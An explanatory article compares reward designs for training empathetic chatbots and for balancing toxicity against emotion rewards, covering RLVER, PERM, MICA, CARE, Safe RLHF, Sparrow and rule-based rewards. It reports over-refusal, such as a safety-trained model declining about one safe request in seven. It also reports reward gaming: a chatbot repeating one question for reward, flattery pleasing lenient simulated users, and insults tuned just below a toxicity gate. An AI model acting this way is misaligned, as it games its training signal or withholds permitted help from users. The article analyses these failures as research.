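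The eight hidden intentions fall into two groups of four. Half of the 500 training users wanted comfort: deep empathy, a patient listener, sincere praise, or agreement that they were not at fault. The other half wanted help with thinking: practical advice, a critical analysis of the problem, an explanation of other people's motives, or guidance towards self-reflection. The 100 test users had the same intentions in similar proportions.

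### What the training achieved

Wang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general chatbot with 7 billion parameters, and used DeepSeek-V3 to simulate the users. Some versions got no reward unless they wrote out their reasoning before each reply. The others answered directly. In the table, a conversation fails if the user's final score is below 10. The last two rows show larger models that were among the benchmark's top five in June 2025.

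| Model | Sentient Benchmark | Failed conversations | Casual chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO, direct replies | 61.7 | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO, reasoning first | 79.2 | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO, direct replies | 68.3 | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO, reasoning first | 72.0 | 10% | 53.0 |
| OpenAI o3 | 62.7 | 14% | 83.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 4% | 83.3 |

The best version's score on the Sentient Benchmark rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 points above o3. On casual chat, for which it had no training, its score rose from 37.8 to 62.1 but was still 21 points below both models. Some of what it learned therefore carried over to ordinary conversation, but not enough to bring it close to much larger models.

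Its other abilities changed little. Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems fell from 77.8 to 76.6 per cent, a coding score rose from 26.7 to 28.0, and a score for following instructions fell from 70.4 to 68.6.

The gap between PPO and GRPO is less certain than it looks in the table, because elsewhere the paper gives the GRPO version with reasoning a score of 77.7, not 72.0. Having the chatbots reason before replying made a more consistent difference. Without this step, they tended to settle on safe phrases such as "I'm here for you". Yet even these versions scored about as well as o3 or better, which suggests that the simulated users were fairly easy to please.

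### A stricter user taught less

Wang and colleagues also built a more demanding simulator. Its users never disclosed their hidden intention, and their mood improved only if the chatbot addressed it explicitly. When the researchers gave both simulators the same replies, users' mood rose after 52 per cent of replies in the default simulator and 33 per cent in the demanding one.

Training with the demanding users produced worse chatbots. On the standard benchmark, the version that reasoned first scored 66.4, compared with 79.2 for the one trained without those users. The version that answered directly scored 19.8, compared with 61.7. The chatbots trained with demanding users also scored lower when tested with demanding users, even though that test should have favored them. The scores were 44.7 against 59.6 with reasoning and 25.9 against 47.7 without.

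The likely reason is that a weak chatbot almost never satisfies a demanding user, so nearly all its conversations earn similarly low rewards. Li and colleagues had the same problem in 2017. Starting with easy users and making them stricter as the chatbot improves might avoid this problem, but the experiment compared only the two fixed settings.

The default users were lenient, which affects the reward. Wang and colleagues describe them as receptive to general encouragement even when a reply doesn't match their goal. The best chatbot scored about 20 points lower with users who insisted on the goal, so some of its 79.2 with the default users probably came from general encouragement.

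### Is the reward verifiable?

A verifiable reward usually means one that a program can check against a known answer, as with a mathematics problem. Wang and colleagues use the word more loosely, calling the emotion score verifiable because the simulator derives each change through written reasoning about the character, the conversation and the goal. A developer can read that reasoning to see why a reply lost 6 points, but can't check whether 6 was right, because there are no real person's feelings to compare it with. They also call the scores deterministic, but that at most makes them repeatable.

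The researchers' main argument against reward gaming is that their users are varied, so a chatbot that praises everyone should please those who want praise but disappoint those who want criticism. They also cite earlier results in which SAGE's scores correlated strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships. That correlation supports using SAGE to compare existing chatbots, but it is weaker support for the scores of a chatbot trained to raise them.

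By default, DeepSeek-V3 simulated the users in both training and testing. The test conversations were new, but a bias in its simulations, such as making users too easily moved by praise, would have raised both the training reward and the final grade. DeepSeek-V3 also labeled the support strategies in the chatbots' replies, so the researchers' account of what the chatbots learned relies on its labels.

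Praise became much more frequent during training, according to those labels. In the best version, deep empathy, which includes restating the user's problem and guessing at unspoken needs, became about eight times as frequent. Advice and problem analysis stayed rare. On a scale from −5 (focused on solutions) to +5 (focused on empathy), the chatbot moved from −4.5 to about +4.

Wang and colleagues interpret this as a shift from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, and call advice and analysis low-effort shortcuts. Yet 51 of the 100 test users wanted advice, analysis or help with self-reflection. Since the overall score was 79.2, these 51 must have averaged at least 59, even if all the others finished at 100. Either the chatbot's empathetic replies contained analysis that the labels missed, or the simulator often accepted comfort from users who were supposed to want something else. Scores for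 each hidden intention would help decide between these explanations.

The researchers tested for one kind of gaming, earning higher scores just by writing more. With PPO, the version that reasoned before answering initially wrote shorter outputs than the version that answered directly, and its outputs grew only after its scores had risen. With GRPO, the reasoning version wrote less for most of the training. Length therefore doesn't explain the higher scores, but a model could still game the reward with brief praise. A language-model judge also rated five qualities, including insight and the usefulness of suggestions, and every trained version beat the original on all five. This is better evidence against gaming because the judge used different criteria, although it was still a language model rating text.

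### Scores from other judges

Two rival groups have since tested RLVER. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran three benchmarks with three newer language models as judges. EQ-Bench 3 tests emotional intelligence through role-play and analysis of conversations. EMPA tracks how well a long conversation meets a simulated user's emotional needs. Each cell gives the untrained Qwen2.5-7B's score, then RLVER's.

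| Judge | Sentient Benchmark | EQ-Bench 3 | EMPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 → 46.5 | 42.5 → 44.2 | 15.4 → 26.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 → 53.1 | 43.4 → 44.0 | 16.0 → 14.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.9 → 65.0 | 32.1 → 32.0 | 23.0 → 19.2 |

RLVER's improvement on its own benchmark remains when judges other than DeepSeek-V3 do the scoring, so it wasn't only a quirk of that model. But it shrinks from 66 points to between 33 and 46, and two of the judges gave RLVER a lower score than Wang and colleagues reported for any version trained with the default users. On EQ-Bench 3, the improvement almost disappears. On EMPA, two of the three judges rated the untrained chatbot higher.

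In *PERM*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found much the same on EQ-Bench 3, where the released RLVER model scored 61.8 and the untrained chatbot scored 60.1. Running the untrained chatbot eight times and keeping the best score gave 61.6, a gain almost as large as the one from RLVER training. Both groups were promoting their own methods, and an independent team might have got better results from RLVER. Still, their agreement makes it unlikely that the original 66-point rise reflects an equally large rise in general emotional skill.

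### PERM: scoring both sides of the exchange

If a reward depends only on how the user feels, a chatbot can earn it without understanding the user. PERM also scores the chatbot's side of the exchange. It follows the Empathy Cycle, a theory psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard set out in 1981. In this cycle, a supporter understands someone's feelings and expresses that understanding, and the other person perceives it.

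The chatbot first writes an analysis of the user's situation and then a reply. A language-model judge scores the analysis for how well it identifies the user's emotions, their causes and any unspoken needs. It scores the reply for how well it expresses that understanding, and then scores it again from the position of the user receiving it. The program combines the three scores with a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply:

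empathy reward = 3 / (1/understanding + 1/expression + 1/reception)

A fourth score comes from the viewpoint of a bystander, who marks down repetition, flattery and factual errors. The final reward is the empathy reward minus half the amount by which the bystander's score falls short of 1. Suppose a gushing reply gets 0.8 for expression and 0.8 for reception, but the analysis behind it gets 0.2. The empathy reward is the harmonic mean of these scores, 0.4, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.6. If the bystander's score is 0.6, the penalty is 0.2 and the final reward is 0.2.

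Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 3,000 situations from EmpatheticDialogues, to which GPT-4o had added detail. The chatbot's EQ-Bench 3 score rose from 60.1 to 66.6. When it was trained with a general-purpose preference reward model instead, the score reached 62.3.

They then removed one part of the reward at a time. Without the score for understanding, the chatbot's overall score fell to 62.3, which erased two-thirds of the improvement. Without the score for the user's reception, it fell only to 65.6, so the user's simulated feelings mattered much less than the check on whether the chatbot had understood the situation. Without the bystander, the chatbot showed more warmth and empathy, but it handled situations less well in practice and its overall score fell to 64.9.

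One result casts doubt on the benchmark. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen on human-written replies, and its humanlikeness score fell from 10.2 to 4.5 out of 20. They blame the uneven quality of those replies, which may well explain a drop in insight or warmth. But if a chatbot scores as less human after being trained on human writing, the judge may be rewarding the style of other language models.

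PERM also learns from single replies, so it can't teach a chatbot to ask a question now and offer advice later.

### MICA: rewarding the change at each turn

RLVER gives one score to a whole conversation, so a good reply in a failed conversation gets the same low score as the bad ones. LUSTER compares replies to the same message, but this method is hard to extend to long conversations. Each simulated user reacts differently after the first reply, and by the third turn no two conversations are in the same state. Trying several replies at every turn would produce far more conversations than researchers can run.

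Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, instead rewarded each reply for how much it improved the user's state. They adapted EMPA, which describes a user's unmet needs with three coordinates: the need to make sense of the situation (x), the need for emotional comfort (y) and the need for encouragement to act (z). The distance from zero measures the total need, and the reward is the amount by which a reply shortens it:

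d = √(x² + y² + z²)

reward at turn t = d(t−1) − d(t)

Suppose a user starts at (3, 4, 0), a distance of 5. A comforting reply moves the user to (3, 1, 0), a distance of 3.16, and earns a reward of 1.84. A clumsy reply then moves the user to (3, 2, 0), a distance of 3.61, and earns −0.44. The clumsy reply made things worse, but it would look like an improvement on the starting point if it were judged only by the remaining distance.

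As with the sentence rewards of Wu and colleagues, the two rewards add up to the total progress, 5 − 3.61. Zhang and colleagues also credit each reply with later progress, discounted by 5 per cent per turn. The next reward is negative, so the comforting reply gets 1.84 − 0.95 × 0.44, or about 1.42. They compare this longer-term figure only with figures from the same turn of other conversations, because it changes systematically as conversations go on. They compare the immediate reward with those from all turns, then average the two results to get the advantage.

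MICA raised Qwen2.5-7B's EMPA score from 15.7 to 58.2. A version that used the same judge but added the same changes in distance into a single reward for the conversation reached only 31.7. Another version, which rewarded each turn for its own change but left out MICA's two-part comparison, reached 50.3, so most of MICA's lead over the single reward came from scoring each turn. With Qwen3-8B, the corresponding scores were closer together, at 33.6, 36.9 and 41.5.

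MICA also avoids some of RLVER's circularity. Zhang and colleagues trained with Qwen3-235B instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model the EMPA test was designed for. Replacing the training judge with either of two other models changed the final EMPA score by less than 2 points. But the training environment and the test are still both based on EMPA's idea of what users need, and gains on other tests were modest. EQ-Bench rose from 54.5 to 55.8, and accuracy on EmoBench, a test of emotional understanding, rose from 51.5 to 54.2 per cent.

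When Huang and colleagues reproduced MICA, their version scored 52.1 on EMPA with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge but 28.1 with Gemini and 25.4 with GPT-5.5. The untrained chatbot scored 23.0 with GPT-5.5. Their reproduction may have been weaker than the original, but that wouldn't explain why its score nearly doubled with a different judge.

### CARE: criteria that change with the conversation

Someone who has just lost a job may need comfort in the first message and help with a budget in the tenth. Huang and colleagues argue that the scoring criteria should change with the user's needs. Their method, context-adaptive rubric evolution (CARE), uses an additional language model to write new criteria before each reply. It also sets weights for understanding, emotional comfort and practical encouragement. A judge scores the reply on each criterion, and the weighted average is the reward.

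In one conversation, a parent took a son's withdrawal as a personal failure, and the model gave comfort a weight of 0.45. In another, a user had a leaking pipe and a brother who wouldn't help, and the model gave practical encouragement a weight of 0.45 and comfort 0.25. The reply about the pipe averaged 3.5 out of 5 for encouragement, 3.5 for understanding and 2.5 for comfort, for a weighted score of 3.25. With the parent's weights, it would have scored 3.05. Even a difference this small can change which reply GRPO training favors.

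The model that writes the criteria learned in two stages. It first imitated about 1,500 sets of criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written for existing support conversations. Huang and colleagues then trained it on 2,800 pairs of replies in which annotators had chosen the better one, rewarding criteria that gave the chosen reply a higher score. Before the second stage, throughout a conversation, its criteria gave the most weight to understanding. Afterwards, they favored comfort in the early turns and understanding from about the eighth turn.

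The researchers replaced RLVER's reward with CARE and tested the resulting chatbots on the Sentient Benchmark, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge.

| Reward | Sentient Benchmark |
|---|---|
| RLVER's original reward | 46.5 |
| CARE without the annotators' choices | 28.2 |
| CARE with fixed criteria | 41.6 |
| CARE with equal weights | 64.2 |
| Full CARE | 91.4 |

Criteria learned only from another language model did worse than RLVER's original reward, while learning from people's choices more than tripled the score. But on 166 new pairs of replies, the finished criteria favored the annotators' preferred reply only 59 per cent of the time. They favored the other reply in 29 per cent of cases and neither in the rest.

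CARE also scored higher than RLVER on all three benchmarks with the other two judges. On the Sentient Benchmark it reached 98.9 with Gemini, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress. But the size of the improvement depends heavily on the judge. On EMPA, CARE scored 95.8 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 83.5 with Gemini and 38.4 with GPT-5.5. The training scores came from a smaller DeepSeek model, which may have raised the DeepSeek-V4-Pro score but can't explain the high score from Gemini. On EQ-Bench 3, GPT-5.5 rated the trained chatbot more insightful than the untrained version but less warm, at 7.8 out of 20 compared with 9.7.

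### What people chose

These four papers report no trial in which people talked to one of the trained chatbots about their own problems. The closest evidence comes from two studies in which people read replies and picked the better one.

To evaluate PERM, 68 participants compared replies from different chatbots. They found PERM more empathetic than the untrained Qwen in 62.5 per cent of comparisons on EmpatheticDialogues and 68.8 per cent on situations from EQ-Bench 3. Against a chatbot trained with a general-purpose preference reward model, PERM won 66.7 per cent of the empathy comparisons on EQ-Bench but exactly half on EmpatheticDialogues, which it had trained on. The margins of error are about 10 percentage points, so PERM's lead over the untrained Qwen is fairly secure, but its lead over the preference-trained chatbot may depend on the kind of situation.

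Huang and colleagues asked 15 annotators with a background in psychology to choose among replies from RLVER, their reproduction of MICA, and RLVER retrained with CARE. The replies answered the last message in each of 50 support conversations, and the annotators didn't know which chatbot wrote each reply. The percentages leave out ties.

| Chatbot | Sentient Benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge | Share of annotators' choices |
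|---|---|---|
| RLVER | 46.5 | 24.6% |
| MICA | 79.0 | 23.9% |
| RLVER retrained with CARE | 91.4 | 51.5% |

The annotators and the benchmark both ranked CARE first. CARE had an advantage, since its criteria were learned from annotators' choices in the same collection of conversations, though not from these 50. MICA led RLVER by more than 32 points on the benchmark, yet the annotators chose its replies no more often than RLVER's. MICA may be better at steering a long conversation, which annotators can't judge from a single reply. If it isn't, much of its lead comes from qualities that a simulated user rewards and a human reader doesn't notice.

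## What happens when hate and emotion rewards are combined?

Using both rewards should discourage faults that each allows on its own. A chatbot rewarded only for the user's mood can earn reward for an insult if the user enjoys it, and one rewarded only for low toxicity can earn it by giving everyone the same bland reply. The developer then has to decide how much positive emotion offsets a given amount of toxicity.

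### An early chatbot with five rewards

Saleh and colleagues used both kinds of reward in 2019. Their hate detector was a simple statistical classifier trained on about 160,000 online comments. The chatbot lost reward in proportion to the estimated probability that its reply was toxic. DeepMoji supplied the emotion reward, which was higher for replies that suited positive emojis.

The other three rewards were for conversational skill. The chatbot gained reward for asking questions, which the program recognised by a question word and a question mark. It lost reward for repeating words from its own earlier turns, except very common words and question words. It gained reward when its reply was close in meaning to the other speaker's message.

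The starting model was VHRED, a recurrent network that Saleh and colleagues trained on 109,000 casual conversations from Reddit. VHRED first draws a vector of 600 numbers that represents the next reply as a whole, then writes the reply word by word from that vector. This allowed the researchers to compare two ways of learning from rewards. Word-level training used ordinary REINFORCE to adjust the probability of each word in a vocabulary of 20,000. Utterance-level training also adjusted the probabilities of the vectors, with the loss

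L = −[a · R · ln p(z | s) + b · R · ln π(y | z, s)]

Here s is the conversation so far, z is the vector, y is the written reply and R is the discounted sum of later rewards. The constant a sets how strongly the reward affects the choice of vector, and b sets how strongly it affects the choice of words. Changing the vector can turn a whole reply into a question, whereas word-level training has to make that change through many separate word choices.

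During training, the chatbot talked to a frozen copy of itself. Each conversation began with a random opening from the training data, and each side then had three turns. The researchers kept the conversations short because longer ones tended to drift off topic.

When trained with one reward at a time, both methods reduced toxicity and improved sentiment equally well. Saleh and colleagues think this is because both scores depend closely on individual words. Utterance-level training did better on repetition and similarity, which depend on the reply as a whole.

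They also counted swear words in the replies to 10,000 test messages, a check that didn't use the classifier. The starting model swore in about 150 replies (1.5 per cent), and training against toxicity reduced this to fewer than 50. But swear words are the easiest kind of toxicity to detect, and the count leaves out insults that don't contain any. Clean replies could also make little sense, as when a user called the chatbot an idiot and it answered that it was in its sunroom a lot.

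### What users thought of it

Saleh and colleagues recruited 100 online workers to chat with the systems about anything they liked. The workers rated each chatbot from 1 to 7 on overall quality, fluency, variety and how well its replies took account of what they had written. These are the results for the chatbots trained with all five rewards.

| Chatbot | Quality | Fluency | Variety | Attention to the user | Total |
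|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.84 | 4.53 | 4.43 | 2.47 | 14.27 |
| Word-level training | 2.89 | 4.47 | 3.67 | 2.80 | 13.84 |
| Utterance-level training | 2.91 | 4.65 | 4.26 | 2.67 | 14.49 |

Word-level training made the chatbot less toxic and more positive, but its total rating fell, almost entirely because it scored lower on variety. Its score for attention to the user improved. Utterance-level training raised the total by 0.22 points on a scale from 4 to 28. The paper reports no margins of error for these ratings. If individual workers' totals had a standard deviation of 4 points, an average over 100 workers would have a standard error of 0.4, nearly twice the improvement. The safest reading is that utterance-level training made the chatbot less toxic and more positive without lowering its ratings.

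The experiment also can't show how the hate and emotion rewards work as a pair, because no chatbot was trained with just those two. In the combined reward, they had a fifth of the total weight:

R = 0.5 · repetition + 0.25 · question + 0.15 · sentiment + 0.05 · similarity + 0.05 · toxicity

Toxicity can affect the combined reward more than a reader would expect from its small weight. Before adding the scores, the program subtracted each score's average and divided by its standard deviation, which magnifies rare events. Suppose the classifier gave a score of 1 to the 1.5 per cent of replies with a swear word and 0 to all others. The standard deviation would be about 0.12, so swearing would lower the reward by 0.05/0.12, or about 0.4. If half of all replies contained a question, asking one would raise it by 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. A swear word would therefore cancel most of the reward for a question,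 although the weight on toxicity is only a fifth as large.

In a separate study, users rated chatbots each trained with a single reward. The paper's printed totals are 1.2 to 1.6 points lower than the sums of the four ratings beside them, so the table shows the printed total first and the sum in brackets.

| Only reward | Word-level training | Utterance-level training |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 12.10 (13.50) | 11.14 (12.32) |
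| Sentiment | 12.43 (13.68) | 12.28 (13.84) |
| Low toxicity | 11.98 (13.44) | 12.82 (14.32) |
| Low repetition | 11.92 (13.34) | 13.12 (14.64) |
| Questions | 9.80 (11.23) | 14.14 (15.48) |

The ranking within each column is the same whether we use the printed totals or the sums, but the choice affects the case for combining rewards. By the printed totals, every single-reward chatbot scored below the utterance-level chatbot with all five rewards, which scored 14.49. By the sums, the utterance-level chatbots trained only to ask questions or only to avoid repetition scored above 14.49. The two studies may not be strictly comparable, but they give no clear sign that users preferred the combination.

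The question reward produced the best chatbot when training was at the utterance level and the worst when it was at the word level. The word-level chatbot quickly learned to repeat one question, which earned a reward each time because it contained a question word and a question mark. Users rated its variety 2.45, compared with 4.47 for the utterance-level version. Saleh and colleagues wanted the combined reward to prevent such tricks, because a chatbot that repeats itself scores lower on another part of the reward.

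The repetitive chatbot also had the longest conversations in its study, with an average length of 12.98, compared with 11.68 for the best-rated one. Saleh and colleagues say their five-reward chatbot led to longer chats, which they treat as a sign of interest. But people may keep replying only because the chatbot keeps asking them questions.

### Choosing the weights

Which reply earns the higher reward can depend on how the developer combines the hate and emotion scores. In an invented example, a user writes, "My manager humiliated me in front of the whole team." Reply X is "What a pathetic little worm! You're worth ten of him." Reply Y is "I'm sorry. That sounds unpleasant." A hate detector gives X a toxicity score of 0.6 and Y 0.05. An emotion model that predicts how much better the user will feel gives X 0.95 and Y 0.30.

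| Reward | Reply X | Reply Y | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion − toxicity | 0.35 | 0.25 | X |
| Emotion − 2 × toxicity | −0.25 | 0.20 | Y |
| Emotion × (1 − toxicity) | 0.38 | 0.29 | X |
| Emotion, or 0 if toxicity is above 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 | Y |

In a weighted sum, the two replies swap order when the weight on toxicity passes 0.65/0.55, or about 1.18. A developer couldn't tell from the number alone that 1.18 matters, and training magnifies the effect of crossing it. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either reply, training at β = 0.1 makes it choose X 73 per cent of the time with a toxicity weight of 1 and about 1 per cent of the time with a weight of 2.

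Developers still set such weights largely by judgement. Zhang and Ive (2025), in *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation*, trained the smallest version of GPT-2 with PPO to suggest replies to therapists. They used five rewards and no toxicity penalty:

R = 1.1 · quality + 1.2 · emotion label + 1.1 · relevance + 0.7 · empathy + 0.7 · sentiment

The quality score penalises repetitive and incoherent text. The relevance score measures how close the reply is in meaning to the user's message, and two ready-made classifiers score the reply for empathy and positive sentiment. After each reply, the model also picks one of seven labels for the therapist's emotion, such as sadness, joy or neutral, and gets the highest reward when its choice matches the label in the data. The training conversations came from *In Treatment*, a television drama about therapists and patients.

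The trained model chose the right label 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 67.0 per cent for the original GPT-2. (For the version trained only by imitation, the paper gives both 92.3 and 95.4 per cent.) But most of the therapists' labels were neutral, and Zhang and Ive acknowledge that the model learned to favor that label too much. A correct label also doesn't make the reply appropriate. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, gave the replies an average of 1.72 out of 5, barely above the 1.66 for imitation alone.

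The weights may have contributed to the poor replies. When a user said they didn't know how to respond to an ex who kept texting, the model sometimes answered, "So you're not sure how to respond?" Zhang and Ive suspect that they weighted relevance too heavily, because a reply that restates the message is very close to it in meaning. They had tried several configurations but hadn't optimised the weights systematically.

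Parts of this reward also favor opposite replies. Zhang and Ive argue that a patient having flashbacks needs a neutral, grounding reply, and that telling the patient "That must be terrifying – you're so brave" could make things worse. The empathy and sentiment classifiers would probably score that sentence highly. Since the model writes the emotion label separately, it could even earn all three rewards by writing that sentence and labeling it neutral.

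### Gates

A gate withholds the emotion reward from any reply that fails a toxicity test, so a high emotion score cannot make up for failing the test. In the example, X gets no reward because its toxicity is above 0.5. The second reward in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* similarly caps the score of an unsafe reply, however helpful it is.

The drawback of a gate is that it doesn't penalize toxicity below the threshold. If the chatbot softens "pathetic little worm" just enough to score 0.49, its reply gets the full 0.95 and easily outscores Y. Training against a gate can therefore produce replies that are as insulting as the threshold allows. Adding a small toxicity penalty below the threshold would reduce this incentive, but the developer would then have to choose both a threshold and a weight.

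Gates can also leave a weak chatbot with nothing to learn from, since every reply it samples may fail. *CARE* (2025), an emotional support system unrelated to Huang and colleagues' method of the same name, has several gates in a row. The chatbot writes its reasoning in four steps before it replies. It gets a positive reward only if the format is correct, the steps are in the right order and its support strategy matches the one in the training data. Because a dataset often records just one strategy for each message, a sensible alternative would fail the last gate.

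### A limit with an adjustable weight

A developer may find it easier to say how much toxicity is acceptable than to say what it is worth in good feeling. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, set a limit on harm and let training find the weight. They trained a reward model R on people's judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model C on judgements of harm. The aim is to

maximize the average of R, while keeping the average of C at or below a limit c

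During training, the chatbot is rewarded with R − λC, apart from a scaling factor and the KL penalty. The multiplier λ is the weight on harm, and the program keeps adjusting it:

ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α · λ(old) · (average cost − c)

If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and the penalty for harm grows. If it is below the limit, λ falls and training gives relatively more weight to helpfulness. With λ = 1 and a step size α of 0.04, an average cost one unit above the limit raises λ to about 1.04.

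Suppose the developer limits average toxicity to 0.2 for replies X and Y and uses the emotion score as R. Without the KL penalty, the best policy gives reply X about 27 per cent of the time, because 0.27 × 0.6 + 0.73 × 0.05 is about 0.2. The multiplier settles at 1.18, the weight at which X and Y get the same reward. The limit therefore leads to a weighted sum, but the developer doesn't have to guess the weight.

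The example also shows the method's main weakness, which is that it limits only the average toxicity. The chatbot stays within its limit, yet more than a quarter of these users still read about a pathetic little worm. The average is also taken across different conversations, so harmless ones can offset toxic ones. If nine in ten conversations are about recipes and the weather and have a toxicity of 0.02, the chatbot could give a reply with the maximum score of 1 in all the remaining conversations, and the average would still be only about 0.12.

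Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint so that every reply had to be safe. They later required replies to be safe only on average, because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee safety for all possible replies.

They tested the method on Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Crowdworkers judged replies against 14 kinds of harm, including hate speech, offensive language and discrimination. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful replies on a set of mostly risky prompts fell from 53.1 to 2.5 per cent. Human raters also scored the final chatbot 364 points higher than the original for helpfulness on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. On the usual version of that scale, this means people would prefer the final chatbot in about 89 per cent of comparisons. The limit was only one cause of the improvement, because the researchers also added prompts that had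 drawn harmful replies from the previous version and collected new judgements in each round.

Dai and colleagues provide better evidence for the adjustable multiplier by comparing it directly with fixed weights. They also trained chatbots with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. Chatbots trained with very low or very high weights did well on one goal but poorly on the other. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better but still produced smaller improvements than the adjustable multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. They didn't test any weights between 1 and 2, where a good fixed weight might lie. Their method also still required tuning, as they lowered the limit from 0 to −3 after the first round.

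Two of their other findings matter for using a hate detector as the cost. When they used the output of an ordinary safety classifier in place of their cost model, the chatbot's harmlessness improved far less. Their cost model had also been trained on comparisons of which of two replies was more harmful, so it could probably distinguish degrees of harm better. They also found that labels were more consistent when people judged helpfulness and harm separately. Crowdworkers agreed 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent when they had to give one overall preference.

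Later researchers have tried to strengthen the constraint. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) distinguishes the average limit from a test of each reply, which counts a reply as safe only if its own cost is at most zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* argues that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the finished chatbot meets even the average limit. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends such guarantees to the trial versions of a chatbot that people must rate during training. The method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off as the chatbot writes and leaves its parameters unchanged, so developers don't have to retrain it.

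### Many small rules

A single toxicity score doesn't show what is wrong with a reply. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) replaced it with 23 written rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answers factual questions. The rules forbid threats, stereotypes and financial advice, among other things.

People saw one rule at a time, tried to make the chatbot break it, and reported whether they had succeeded. A rule reward model learned from these reports to predict whether a conversation breaks a given rule. Other models learned which replies people preferred. Reinforcement learning then raised the preference scores and lowered the predicted rate of violations at the same time. People preferred the resulting chatbot, Sparrow, to versions that had only been prompted, and got it to break the chosen rule in 8 per cent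 of attempts.

A safety rule can conflict with an emotion reward. For example, one of Sparrow's rules forbids the chatbot from claiming to have feelings. "I'm heartbroken for you" breaks that rule, but an empathy classifier could well give it a high score.

OpenAI researchers divided the judgement into still smaller parts. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it contains an apology, insults the user or uses judgmental language. The model's probability of "yes" to each question becomes a feature φ, and the total reward is

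R(total) = R(preference model) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Rules written by the researchers rank the possible kinds of reply, and a program finds weights that reproduce the ranking. For each pair of replies, it calculates the loss

max(0, 1 + R(worse reply) − R(better reply))

The loss is zero when the better reply scores at least one point higher than the other. In the example, suppose a rule ranks Y above X because X contains an insult, and the emotion score replaces the preference model. With a toxicity weight of 1, the loss is 1 + 0.35 − 0.25 = 1.10. A weight of 2 reduces it to 0.55. A weight of 3 gives X a score of −0.85 and Y a score of 0.15, so the loss is zero. The developer chooses how the replies should rank, and that ranking determines the weight.

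Mu and colleagues compared three large models on 353 prompts. Human raters checked whether the models avoided disallowed content and answered safe requests. The F1 score combines the two.

| Training | No disallowed content | Safe requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness preferences only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety judgements added | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

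Training with the rules achieved the best balance, while training with the human judgements made the chatbot refuse about one safe request in seven. An earlier version had refused every safe request. Only a third of the safe requests in its training data came with an example of a bad refusal, so the preference model hadn't learned that refusing could be wrong. The raters in this comparison were members of the research team, but they didn't know which model had written each reply.

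The rules also cover tone. When a user asks for hateful content, the ideal reply is a short apology and a plain refusal, without criticism of the user. When a user talks about suicide, the reply should acknowledge the person's emotional state and gently encourage them to seek help. Few emotion classifiers would distinguish "I'm really sorry to hear that you're feeling this way" from "I'm really bummed to hear you say that", but under the rules the first is ideal and the second loses reward because the chatbot claims a human emotion.

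There is less evidence that the rules produced the right tone for people in distress. The 353 prompts in the human evaluation were either safe requests or requests that called for a plain refusal. In automatic tests, the chatbot's style was poor when users mentioned self-harm, but it improved when the researchers included about four times as many of these conversations in training. The method also needs a capable model to answer the questions, since the largest model averaged 94 per cent accuracy and the smallest 44 per cent.

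### When a user voices hatred and wants sympathy

Hate and emotion rewards conflict most sharply when a message contains both hatred and distress. Suppose a user writes, "I lost my job today. They kept the immigrants because they're cheap. I hate them all." The chatbot could agree: "You're right to hate them. That job was yours." It could rebuke the user: "Hating people for where they come from is wrong." Or it could sympathize but disagree: "I'm so sorry about your job. I don't think the immigrants are to blame, though. How are you managing?"

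The invented toxicity scores below come from two detectors, one that reads only the reply and one that also reads the user's message.

| Reply | Emotion | Toxicity, reply only | Toxicity, with the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Sympathy with disagreement | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Rebuke | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

With the first detector, agreement has the best score for both emotion and toxicity, so the sympathetic reply can't win under any gate, limit or positive weights. The sympathetic reply scores worse on toxicity because it mentions immigrants.

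With the second detector, the sympathetic reply scores highest at any toxicity weight between about 0.43 and 10. At lower weights the chatbot agrees with the hatred, and at higher weights it gives the rebuke. The exact weight hardly matters once the detector takes the conversation into account, but Baheti and colleagues found that detecting agreement with a hateful remark is still difficult.

OpenAI's rules prescribe a tone for each category of request, so the result would depend on how the program classified this message. If the message was classified as a request for hateful content, the ideal reply would be a brief apology and a refusal, and any further sympathy would reduce the reward. If it was classified as safe, the chatbot could discuss the lost job.

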